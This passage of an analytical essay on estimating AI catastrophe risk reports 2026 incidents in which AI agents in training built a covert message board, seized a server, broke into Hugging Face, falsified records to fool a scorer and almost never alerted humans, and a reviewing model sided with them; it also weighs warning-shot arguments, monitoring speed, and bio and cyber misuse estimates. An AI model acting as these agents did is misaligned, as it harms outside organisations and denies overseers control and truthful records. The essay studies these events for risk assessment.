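|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents start a message board in training | 13 May | Around 26 May | 5 August | OpenAI takes the server offline on 5 July |
| OpenAI's agents gain control of that server | 26 June | 27 June | 5 August | The same |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | OpenAI blocks the test on 20 July and stops the main model on 25 July |
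| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic announces a halt to external hacking tests on 31 August |
| An OpenAI model in training reaches an outside chatbot | 20 September | 20 September | By 25 September | OpenAI pauses frontier training on 20 September |

In June, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within a day, and staff traced the activity to a hacking test whose agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call responders then advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI took the server offline eight days later, after the agents' traffic had crashed it. The company resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes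 that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI says it trained the internal research agents during the weeks when the message board and the unintended internet access existed. If training rewarded agents for using them, then besides losing time, ignoring the warning in May helped produce the model that led the attack in July.

The alert on 19 July came from an attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure, separate from the one on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already cut off its intruders on 13 July, two days after the break-in, without knowing whose they were. Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Hugging Face's response is the most encouraging part of the episode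 because it shows that people can stop an attack before they understand it.

OpenAI can now stop the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). That figure excludes the time needed to notice a problem, understand it and decide what to do. The ability to stop workloads this quickly would have made little difference in the summer, because in June nobody gave the order even though OpenAI noticed the problem quickly, and in July eight days passed before it noticed anything.

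OpenAI responded much faster in September, pausing training on the day of the incident, whereas in July it had taken nine days to block the test. Part of the improvement must come from the new safeguards, but the September case was also easier, because it involved one model doing something OpenAI had spent two months preparing to catch.

### What companies and governments did next

OpenAI paused one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The company said its new rules were part of a general tightening as models became more capable, not simply a reaction to the breach.

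The September pause lasted 11 days. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI used it to have teams of its own agents attack its defences, and that they found vulnerabilities in nearly all the services that still connected the training environment to the outside. OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October with no live internet access. Models now learn to browse using saved pages. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling this an "offline world".

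OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters reported in September that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, gives the decision to hold back the model as an example of pacing releases and says that the company now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for such documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

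Anthropic's record shows that a company's promises may predict little about what it does. In February, it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Yet in August it reported pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. This is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a long pause, because a narrow pause of a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the kind the old pledge covered.

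Governments have done less. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and unenforceable in court. Days earlier, Trump had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of frontier models, is legally binding but takes effect only in January 2027. The state had finalised it by April 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, so it was not a response to the summer's events.

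### The warning-shot argument

Carlsmith gave warning shots as a reason people might avoid a trillion dollars of damage. The argument is that small failures will come before large ones, and that people will notice them, understand them, and change how they build and use later systems. Each of these steps could fail, and the events of 2026 bear on all of them.

An optimist can point out that the warning came early and did little harm. OpenAI stopped profitable work twice, delayed a product and rebuilt its training environment, although no law forced it to. It says meeting its new security standards has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also let outside researchers read over a thousand unredacted records, and invited them back twice when they needed more data. The response became faster between June and September, as it should if people are learning from warning shots.

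A pessimist can reply that the same company had received warnings since May and acted decisively only after breaking into somebody else's systems. The two pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days. Outside scrutiny was narrow. OpenAI set the dates for METR's inquiry, and the two agreed on seven questions, which didn't include how the behaviour arose in training. METR couldn't query the main model. OpenAI could also redact the report, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. One LessWrong commenter objected that a company with that much control can't call the result independent. In October, METR and Redwood reported more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI says it has patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

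Both accounts are accurate, but they lead to different estimates. If the optimist lowers Carlsmith's credence for damaging failures from 65% to 50%, and for disempowerment from 40% to 30%, the total falls from 5.1% to 3.0%. If the pessimist raises the same two credences to 80% and 50%, the total rises to 7.9%. People who agree on every fact about the summer could therefore differ by a factor of 2.7 because they disagree about how well the response to a small incident predicts the response to a large one.

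The response to a more serious incident could be stronger or weaker. A failure that killed people or cost billions would create pressure that the Hugging Face breach never did, and governments that now prefer voluntary accords might legislate within weeks. But the companies would also have more to lose by stopping. OpenAI could give up 11 days of training without falling far behind its competitors. If safety required a two-year pause, each company would need to believe that the others would pause too, and nothing in 2026 tested that.

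Some fixes could also make later warnings less likely. OpenAI has good reason to train models offline, because doing so protects everyone else's computers, but a model may then first get access to the live internet during deployment. Misbehaviour will still show up in training if the offline environment is realistic enough, but otherwise OpenAI will have removed the setting that exposed it in earlier models.

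### Failures that people can't see or can't catch in time

The July agents made little effort to hide from people, which made them easier to investigate. Their messages were mostly readable, as was their chain of thought, the reasoning they wrote before acting. They often admitted in this reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and they left tens of thousands of messages and files. At least 20% of them showed an interest in tampering with their records, and about 7% falsified some entries in small tests, but where they explained why, they wanted to fool the automated scorer. METR says it can't rule out more sophisticated tampering that it failed to detect.

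A system that did want to hide from people would weaken the second step of the warning-shot argument. Suppose that five small failures come before a catastrophe and that people have an independent 50% chance of noticing each one. The chance that they notice at least one is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. If the system is good at hiding and people have only a 5% chance of noticing each failure, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Even 23% is probably too high, because a system that can hide one failure can usually hide the next in the same way. The 2026 response times can't be used to tell which figure is closer, because they exist only for failures that somebody noticed.

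Carlsmith also expected people to have help from other AI systems, but the summer's evidence is discouraging. Many agents recognised that the attack was wrong or out of scope. METR searched about 1,300 records for any agent that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, but none of them did. METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the records, and found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. Better training or a different model might fix this, but the companies haven't yet shown that AI overseers would report on systems much like themselves.

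Human responses can also be too slow, even when nothing is hidden. The agents gained administrative access across Hugging Face's clusters in less than 13 hours, while OpenAI took nine days to block the test that had launched them. It would have had to respond more than 15 times faster to interrupt them in time. Its September response was fast enough by that standard, but if a system needed only 13 minutes, a person would have no time to read the alert, understand it and decide what to do. Automatic shutdown could act that quickly if the monitor detected the problem and people were willing to accept its false alarms.

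## Estimates of biological and cyber misuse

In misuse, an AI system does what a user with harmful intent asks, so an estimate of misuse needs none of Carlsmith's premises about alignment or power-seeking. Most of its factors concern how many people would attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. Police forces, security companies and laboratories can observe some of this, so misuse estimates contain more measurement than estimates of an AI takeover, though for biological weapons the difference is smaller than one might hope.

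The harms are also much smaller than an existential catastrophe. The biological estimates below concern epidemics that kill more than 10,000 or 100,000 people, and the cyber estimates are in dollars of damage. Using them to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe would require at least one more factor, which none of these studies provides.

### The misuse chain

For one kind of attack, the expected harm per year is

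harm = N × p × u × (1 − d) × D

N is the number of attempts, and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds without AI. Uplift, u, is the factor by which AI multiplies that chance. Defences stop a share d of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and each attack that still succeeds does damage D. AI can also raise N, because more people may attempt an attack that looks feasible.

| Factor | Biological attack | Cyberattack |
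|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Argued from a handful of cases | Partly measured from incident reports |
| Success without AI | Measured for novices on some laboratory tasks, argued for a whole attack | Partly measured from past attacks |
| Uplift | Measured for novices with 2025 models, argued or elicited for later ones | Elicited from experts who see benchmark results |
| Damage | Argued from other kinds of event | Partly measured, with large differences between sources |
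| Defences | Elicited | Partly reflected in past success rates, elicited for new defences |

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, put numbers on a chain of this kind for attacks by one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He put the chance that such an attack causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people at 0.15% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. He estimated that, without new safeguards, the chance would rise to about 1% a year if AI systems enabled another 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped them plan an attack.

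In this scenario, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises 11-fold, from about 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people have no doctorate in laboratory biology, and Righetti thinks they are less likely to try. He puts the rate at about 0.3 attempts per million people a year for those with such a doctorate and 0.06 for science and engineering graduates, though nobody has measured either rate. His baseline range also spans a factor of 70, ten times the effect of the hypothetical AI, so even a perfect measurement of uplift would leave the total risk very uncertain.

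Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% before AI and 0.6% after. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but they were putting their own numbers into Righetti's model, so it is only weak evidence that the model has the right factors.

AI companies may eventually have better data on the number of attempts. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped several attempts this year by scientists to use its models for research that could contribute to biological weapons. But the same research can often lead to a vaccine, so a count of blocked attempts doesn't show how many of the scientists meant harm. It also leaves out anyone Anthropic missed. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that University of Cambridge researchers found in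 July that Boko Haram militants had used several companies' models, including for weapons engineering. However, a group that wants better explosives may not want an epidemic, which would also threaten its own members.

### A laboratory trial with novices

At the end of 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues) found that existing studies of AI and biological risk were at an early stage, often speculative and limited in their methods. The best measurement since then comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. In the trial, 76 people worked with the internet alone, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

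The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory between June and August 2025, working on separate tasks that represented steps in making a virus. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know whether they came from participants with AI or without it. The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI achieved (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

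This null result is weak. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people succeeded. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues pooled results across all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the chance of success somewhat or more than doubled it. They chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it less reliable than the main result. Still, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, so a small benefit is more likely than none.

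Studies of tasks done on a computer have found much more uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with limited training in biology used AI to answer questions and solve problems, sometimes as well as experts or better. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports that the AI users were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet. Anthropic's own tests show the same difference. According to Último Segundo, a 2024 experiment with basic laboratory procedures found no evidence that Claude helped, but in a later test, people using Claude 4 models wrote better hypothetical attack plans than people using the internet.

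Using 4.16 as u in the chain means assuming that good answers on a screen lead to skill in the laboratory. Most biological tests of AI rely on this assumption, and the trial is the best reason to doubt it.

### Why the result doesn't carry over to 2026 models

Whether the trial is reassuring about newer models depends on why AI helped so little. One explanation is that the work requires tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill people learn by practicing and watching others. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which supports this explanation. If tacit knowledge was the main barrier, a model that writes better instructions would make little difference.

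The other explanation is that the models gave bad instructions. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) analysed the models' advice to participants and found that it was frequently wrong. They conclude that tacit knowledge wasn't the only barrier. They also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice, including on choices that the 2025 models got wrong. Better models can correct wrong advice even if users' lab skills don't improve.

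Both explanations are probably partly right, and the trial can't separate them. The newest models its participants used came out in August 2025, and general capabilities have risen quickly since then. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a finding that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. But that finding concerns only the guidance, and the trial showed that guidance may not lead to success. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models.

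Users may also get more help from AI as they gain practice with it. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. But participants who used AI more heavily did no better on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case for frontier models.

They also warn against reading too much danger into any success in the trial. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, the participants did the tasks separately, and nobody was trying to catch them, so the trial probably overstates how close a successful novice is to a working weapon. It probably also understates how much 2026 models can help. The trial provides no evidence about trained biologists, who need less help but may be better at using it. For novices with current models, any uplift between 1 and 4 seems defensible, and choosing a number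 in that range is a matter of argument.

### Forecasts tied to a measurable capability

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to connect tests of AI with the risk of an epidemic. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked people for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how it would change if AI reached certain capabilities. The participants were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. These are the experts' median answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*:

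| Condition | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025, before the study came out. Anyone taking the forecast literally should therefore have raised their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% immediately.

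That would probably be a mistake. A later survey for the institute, begun after August 2025, again produced a median of 0.3%, although o3 had passed the test months before. The two surveys aren't strictly comparable, because they had different participants and the later one also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. But an imagined result could move a forecast more than a real one, because someone asked to suppose that AI will pass a test years ahead of schedule may picture a world in which AI has advanced faster in every way. When a model does pass, people can see that much else has stayed the same.

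The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. Enabling half of all non-experts to make influenza is a far greater change than doing well on a written test, yet the experts gave it the lower figure. Part of the difference may be noise, since these are medians from a few dozen people. Still, the mismatch suggests that the fivefold increase from 0.3% to 1.5% reflects general alarm more than a worked-out account of how doing well on the test would lead to an epidemic.

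Respondents estimated that safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk in the influenza scenario, bringing the total risk down from 1.25% to 0.4%. The safeguards included keeping the weights of frontier models private, making the models harder to trick, and requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. This is the most hopeful number in the study, and it is based entirely on respondents' judgment. Several developers still publish the weights of capable models, so the first safeguard isn't in place. There has been some progress on regulating synthetic DNA. According to a Science headline carried by Homeland Security Newswire, the United States has imposed new rules on ordering it, to "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts.

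The later survey also tested how much a real measurement would change forecasters' estimates. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of the laboratory trial (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists expected 40% of the AI group to succeed, and superforecasters, who came closest, expected 16%. After learning that 5.2% of the AI group had succeeded, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%.

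They also said what a different result would have meant. If a future trial found that AI raised novices' success fivefold, from 5% to 25%, their median for the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%, a little more than double. One way to understand this is to suppose that a share s of the risk comes from people whose success depends on this uplift, while the rest comes from accidents and from people who don't need the help. The total risk is then multiplied by

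1 + s × (u − 1)

Setting u to 5 and the result to 0.7/0.3 gives a share of about a third. With that share, the trial's pooled estimate of 1.42 multiplies the total by about 1.14, and the computer studies' 4.16 multiplies it by about 2.05. Using the computer studies' estimate instead of the trial's would therefore raise the total by less than a factor of two.

Forecasters disagree much more about the rest of the chain. In the first round, a quarter of them put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. The range narrowed considerably after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. They must have learned something from the evidence, but people also tend to move towards a group's view, and the survey results can't be used to separate the two effects.

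### From benchmark scores to cyber risk

Cyberattacks happen every day, so their baseline is much easier to observe than that of biological attacks. It is harder to tell from a model's test results how much the model would add to that baseline. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* noted in March 2025 that no cybersecurity benchmark linked particular scores to particular threats, such as a model's ability to enable an autonomous ransomware attack.

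In December of that year, a team led by the research organisation SaferAI tried to build the link. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from amateurs sending phishing emails to states conducting espionage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The team set the baseline from crime and security data, case studies and expert review. Much of the data was two or three years old, which helped because it predated attackers' wide use of AI.

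To estimate uplift, the researchers used Cybench, which has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. They ranked the tasks by difficulty, then asked experts to estimate each factor for attackers with an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. A computer repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges and combined them into a distribution for the total damage.

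The benchmark score is measured, and so is much of the baseline, but an expert has to judge how much a model with that score would raise the risk above the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack needs five steps and each has a 60% chance of success, so the whole attack succeeds 7.8% of the time. One expert looks at a model's score and thinks the model would raise each step to 70%, which gives 16.8%. Another looks at the same score and thinks 80%, which gives 32.8%. Because they differ by ten points on each step, the first expert estimates that AI roughly doubles the attacker's chance of success, while the second estimates that it roughly quadruples it.

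In the study, the nine human experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their estimates also spread out as the benchmark tasks got harder, and the hardest tasks are the ones that matter for future models. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (manipulating people into giving away access), although several of the nine kinds of attack depend on it.

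The human experts covered only one of the nine kinds of attack. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. Where the two could be compared, the simulated experts predicted less total risk than the human experts and were more confident, so a narrow range from a simulated expert shouldn't count as evidence that the uncertainty is small.

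In the models, the AI systems of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine cases, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. The models are more useful for finding where people disagree, as is the interactive version of Carlsmith's chain.

### Checking the estimates against events

The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), argues that numerical predictions are better than words such as "significantly" because they are easier to prove wrong. This is at least partly true in cybersecurity. If a model predicts that AI will double the number of successful ransomware attacks on small companies, a few years of incident reports could provide strong evidence for or against that prediction.

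There are no comparable data for deliberate epidemics. Righetti's scenario involves one to five people, and no group that small has ever caused an epidemic. People who work on biological risk often cite the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people in Tokyo in 1995, according to The Irish Times. But Aum was a much larger organisation, and it used nerve gas, which isn't contagious. Waiting for more data wouldn't help much either. If the risk were a constant 0.3% a year, there would be an 86% chance of 50 years without such an epidemic. At 1.5% a year, the chance would be 47%. Fifty years without one would therefore favour the lower estimate by less than two to one.

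Cyber models have their own problems. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which followed a workshop with 22 experts, lists problems in structuring a model, choosing scenarios, combining different kinds of evidence, validating the result, and deciding who should build and check the models. The participants widely agreed that benchmarks should fit particular scenarios. A general benchmark can indicate that a capability exists, but it doesn't show how likely anyone is to use it or what harm would follow.

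Most current models treat their factors as independent. But a better AI system will usually help with several steps of an attack at once, so multiplying separate averages gives too low a total, as it can with Carlsmith's premises. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs whose correlation modelers would need to consider. Bayesian networks can handle this better because they explicitly represent how one factor depends on another, but in their standard form they can't represent feedback, such as attackers and defenders repeatedly adapting to each other.

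Validation is hard even with plenty of attacks to study. Victims don't report everything, sources disagree widely about the damage, and incident records rarely say whether an attacker used AI. As more attackers adopt AI, researchers will also have too few recent attacks without it to use as a comparison group. Jackson and colleagues expect that measuring uplift may then require trials with recruited participants, the slow and expensive method that research on biological misuse already depends on.

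## Estimates from historical reference classes

Forecasters can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event by using a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases. They take the frequency of an outcome in that class, called the base rate, as a starting probability, or prior, and then adjust it for how the new case differs. Zachary Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) applies this method to artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses human abilities. He accepts that such a system would be unprecedented but argues that it fits loosely into several classes of past events. He cites research suggesting that people forecast better when they start from a base rate, even if the comparison feels wrong. That research can cover only forecasts that could be checked, so applying it to extinction requires assuming that its findings also hold there.

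The table gives his weighted averages for the first 50 years after superhuman AGI arrives. "AI control" is the share of humanity's current resources that AI would control.

| Reference class | What he counts | Human extinction | AI control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent species | Other species' extinctions and lost resources | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Past inventions | Inventions that might have seemed threatening or transformative | 3.9% | 13.7% |
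| Consumer products | Serious defects in cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% | none |
| Current AI systems | Serious incidents, and work that AI could automate | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Known extinction threats | Estimates for asteroids, supernovae, biological attacks and others | 0.005% | none |
| Governments and corporations | Their share of assets, spending and jobs | none | 20% |

Overall, Freitas-Groff puts the probability that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. He puts the probability of AI control between 5% and 60%, with averages from about 16% to 26%. He describes the work as rough, and some of the arithmetic needs correcting. For example, his 30.5% average for current AI systems is below the range he gives for the same figures, 34.3% to 69.3%.

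The 50-year period starts when superhuman AGI arrives, so the results describe the risk by 2070 only if it arrives almost immediately. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that a less demanding kind of system would be feasible by 2070. Even if superhuman AGI were that likely by then, the 4% estimate would fall to 2.6%.

### From a count to a probability

About half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out shortly after humans reached them. This suggests a 50% prior for a species that meets a much more intelligent newcomer. But Freitas-Groff knows of no other intelligent species that has caused widespread extinctions. Carlsmith made a similar point about chimpanzees, which are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate. Freitas-Groff therefore also spreads the human record over all eight species of great ape, or all 450 or so species of primate:

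- Humans alone: 50% ÷ 1 = 50%
- An average great ape species: 50% ÷ 8 = 6.25%
- An average primate species: 50% ÷ 450 = 0.11%

The estimate falls 450-fold, although the evidence about megafauna is the same in every line. It also depends on which victims are counted. On current trends, about 16% of all mammal species could be gone within 100 years, and starting from that figure gives estimates of 16%, 2% and 0.04%. None of these is obviously the right number. A superhuman AI has more in common with humans than with an average monkey, but people can shape AI, while mammoths could not influence how humans developed.

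Freitas-Groff then has to convert thousands of years of human expansion into 50 years of AI. AI will cause almost none of the extinctions in that time if it changes the world only as fast as a biological species does, but it could cause all of them if its speed depends on how much it computes. He gives weight to both possibilities and takes the computing figures from Cotra's comparison with the brain, so his estimate, which starts from fossils, also includes her uncertainty about brains.

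For inventions, he lists those that might reasonably have looked like a threat to human survival. None of them killed everyone, but a record of zero extinctions doesn't prove that the risk was zero. He starts from a standard statistical prior centred on 50% and updates it on n inventions without an extinction:

P(extinction) = 1 / (2 + 2n)

Freitas-Groff's 50-year figures imply about nine broad categories of threatening invention, or about 81 if each invention counts separately. If n is that count, the estimate is 1/(2 + 2n), which is 5% for nine and 0.6% for 81. Only n comes from history, and the numerator comes entirely from the prior because no extinction has happened. Another common prior, which treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start, gives 1/(2 + n), or 9% for nine categories. We could only have observed zero extinctions, since an invention that killed everyone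 would have left nobody to count it. Freitas-Groff sensibly suggests treating the result as an upper bound.

### How much the choice of class matters

The counts in these calculations are mostly measured, except for some of the known threats. The figure for biological attacks, for instance, extends a power law to eight billion deaths, the same step that made titotal distrust his own estimate for terrorism. But the choice of what to count and how much weight to give it is argued, and it produces most of the spread. The species class gives an extinction risk about 1,200 times higher than the class of known threats. An average of only these two classes would be 3.3% with equal weights and 0.7% with a tenth of the weight on species. Freitas-Groff gives the species class the most weight because he finds it the most informative, and he invites readers to try their own weights.

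The gap between 0.03% and 4% comes from averaging the same estimates in two ways. The 4% is an ordinary weighted average, and the 0.03% is a geometric mean, which very low estimates pull down much further. For two estimates of 10% and 0.001%, the ordinary average is about 5% and the geometric mean is about 0.1%. The ordinary average is correct if exactly one reference class is the right guide and each class's weight is the probability that it is the right one. Under that assumption 4% is the better summary, but it comes almost entirely from the classes with high estimates, so the argument about whether those classes are relevant matters even more.

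Comparisons within a reference class can be more useful than the class average. Freitas-Groff reports that humans wiped out 62% to 80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, compared with 11% to 26% in Eurasia and Africa. This is some evidence that a sudden jump in AI capabilities would be more dangerous than a gradual one, and it doesn't depend on whether the average is calculated by dividing by eight or by 450.

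The figures for AI control vary less, but they are less relevant to a catastrophe estimate. In one of Freitas-Groff's counts, corporations hold over half of the world's assets, which hardly anyone would describe as human disempowerment. He acknowledges that AI control could be good for people. He suggests that existential risk lies between his extinction and control figures, but the control figure is a share of resources rather than a probability, so it can't be an upper limit on the risk.

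He also claims that reference classes show AI risk isn't a case of Pascal's mugging, although most of them don't support a probability of doom above 50%. He seems right about the size of the probability. Even 0.03% is about four times the estimate for a Yellowstone eruption. An estimate far below 1 in 10,000 would have to rely almost entirely on threats like asteroids, which, unlike an AI system, can't pursue a goal that requires killing people. But calling a risk Pascal's mugging also implies that its probability is unsupported, and these classes support the probability only if they are relevant to AI.

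### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that a government has to give reasons when it limits people's freedom. If it stopped companies from releasing open models, for example, the people who would have benefited could fairly ask where its probability of extinction came from. Narayanan and Kapoor think only three kinds of answer could convince a sceptic, and that all three fail for AI extinction.

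The government could base its estimate on past frequencies, as insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers. Choosing a different group of drivers might change that estimate by 20%. Greece leaving the euro was a harder case, because a forecaster could have classed it with failed negotiations or with withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI extinction far more unusual than any of these. They argue that forecasters can't use animal extinctions or the industrial revolution to work out whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things they need to know.

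A tested model could also support an estimate. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. AI risk depends on technology and government, and nobody has a comparable model of those. Carlsmith's chain isn't a tested model, since its numbers are his own judgements.

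Without either, a forecaster could ask to be trusted because of a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. For example, we wouldn't start preparing for aliens to land within a year just because someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections predicted it.

They add that a track record can hardly show whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. In their example, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that showing the first to be better, with 95% confidence, would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score, two common scoring rules.

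This overstates the difficulty. Their calculation assumes the two forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of noise. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under the logarithmic score. A test of only rare events could be much shorter. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none happens. If the forecasts were right, the chance of that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The election forecaster's problem is harder to overcome, since somebody who judges rare floods well may know nothing useful about superintelligence.

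Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that existing estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They say less about why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't reject probabilities for unique events in principle, and they don't object to extinction forecasts in academic work or private decisions. In the introduction to the October 2026 reissue, they add that they aren't accusing forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and that Narayanan advises a forecasting panel of AI experts. They wrote mainly for the policymakers who receive these estimates, and they think the estimates are no more rigorous now than in 2024.

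They would rather policymakers use forecasts of things like job losses, military spending on AI, or performance on realistic tasks, with a clear account of the evidence behind each. They think governments should choose policies that are worthwhile even if the existential risk is negligible, and should not restrict AI development. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) emphasizes reducing uncertainty and building resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), they accept calculations of expected benefit for pandemics but reject them for AI extinction. They cite an estimate that adequate pandemic preparation would cost most countries only $1 to $2 per person a year.

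### Replies to the objection

Governments act on some probability whether or not they state one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a measure costs $50 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe valued at $100 trillion. The measure is worth the money if the risk is above 0.5%, so a government that rejects it on cost grounds is acting as though the risk is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar judgement when they expect readers to dismiss an alien landing. No reference class, tested model or forecasting record covers alien landings, but we can still call one very unlikely.

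This reply shows that policymakers can't avoid the question, but it doesn't make any particular answer reliable. Freitas-Groff's averages of 0.03% and 4% fall on opposite sides of the 0.5% threshold, so they wouldn't settle the decision. The government would also need to know that the measure removes a tenth of the risk. One reader of the 2024 essay commented that this is especially hard to know for AI, because there is no clear baseline without safety work. Companies already try to make their systems controllable, since customers want products that follow instructions.

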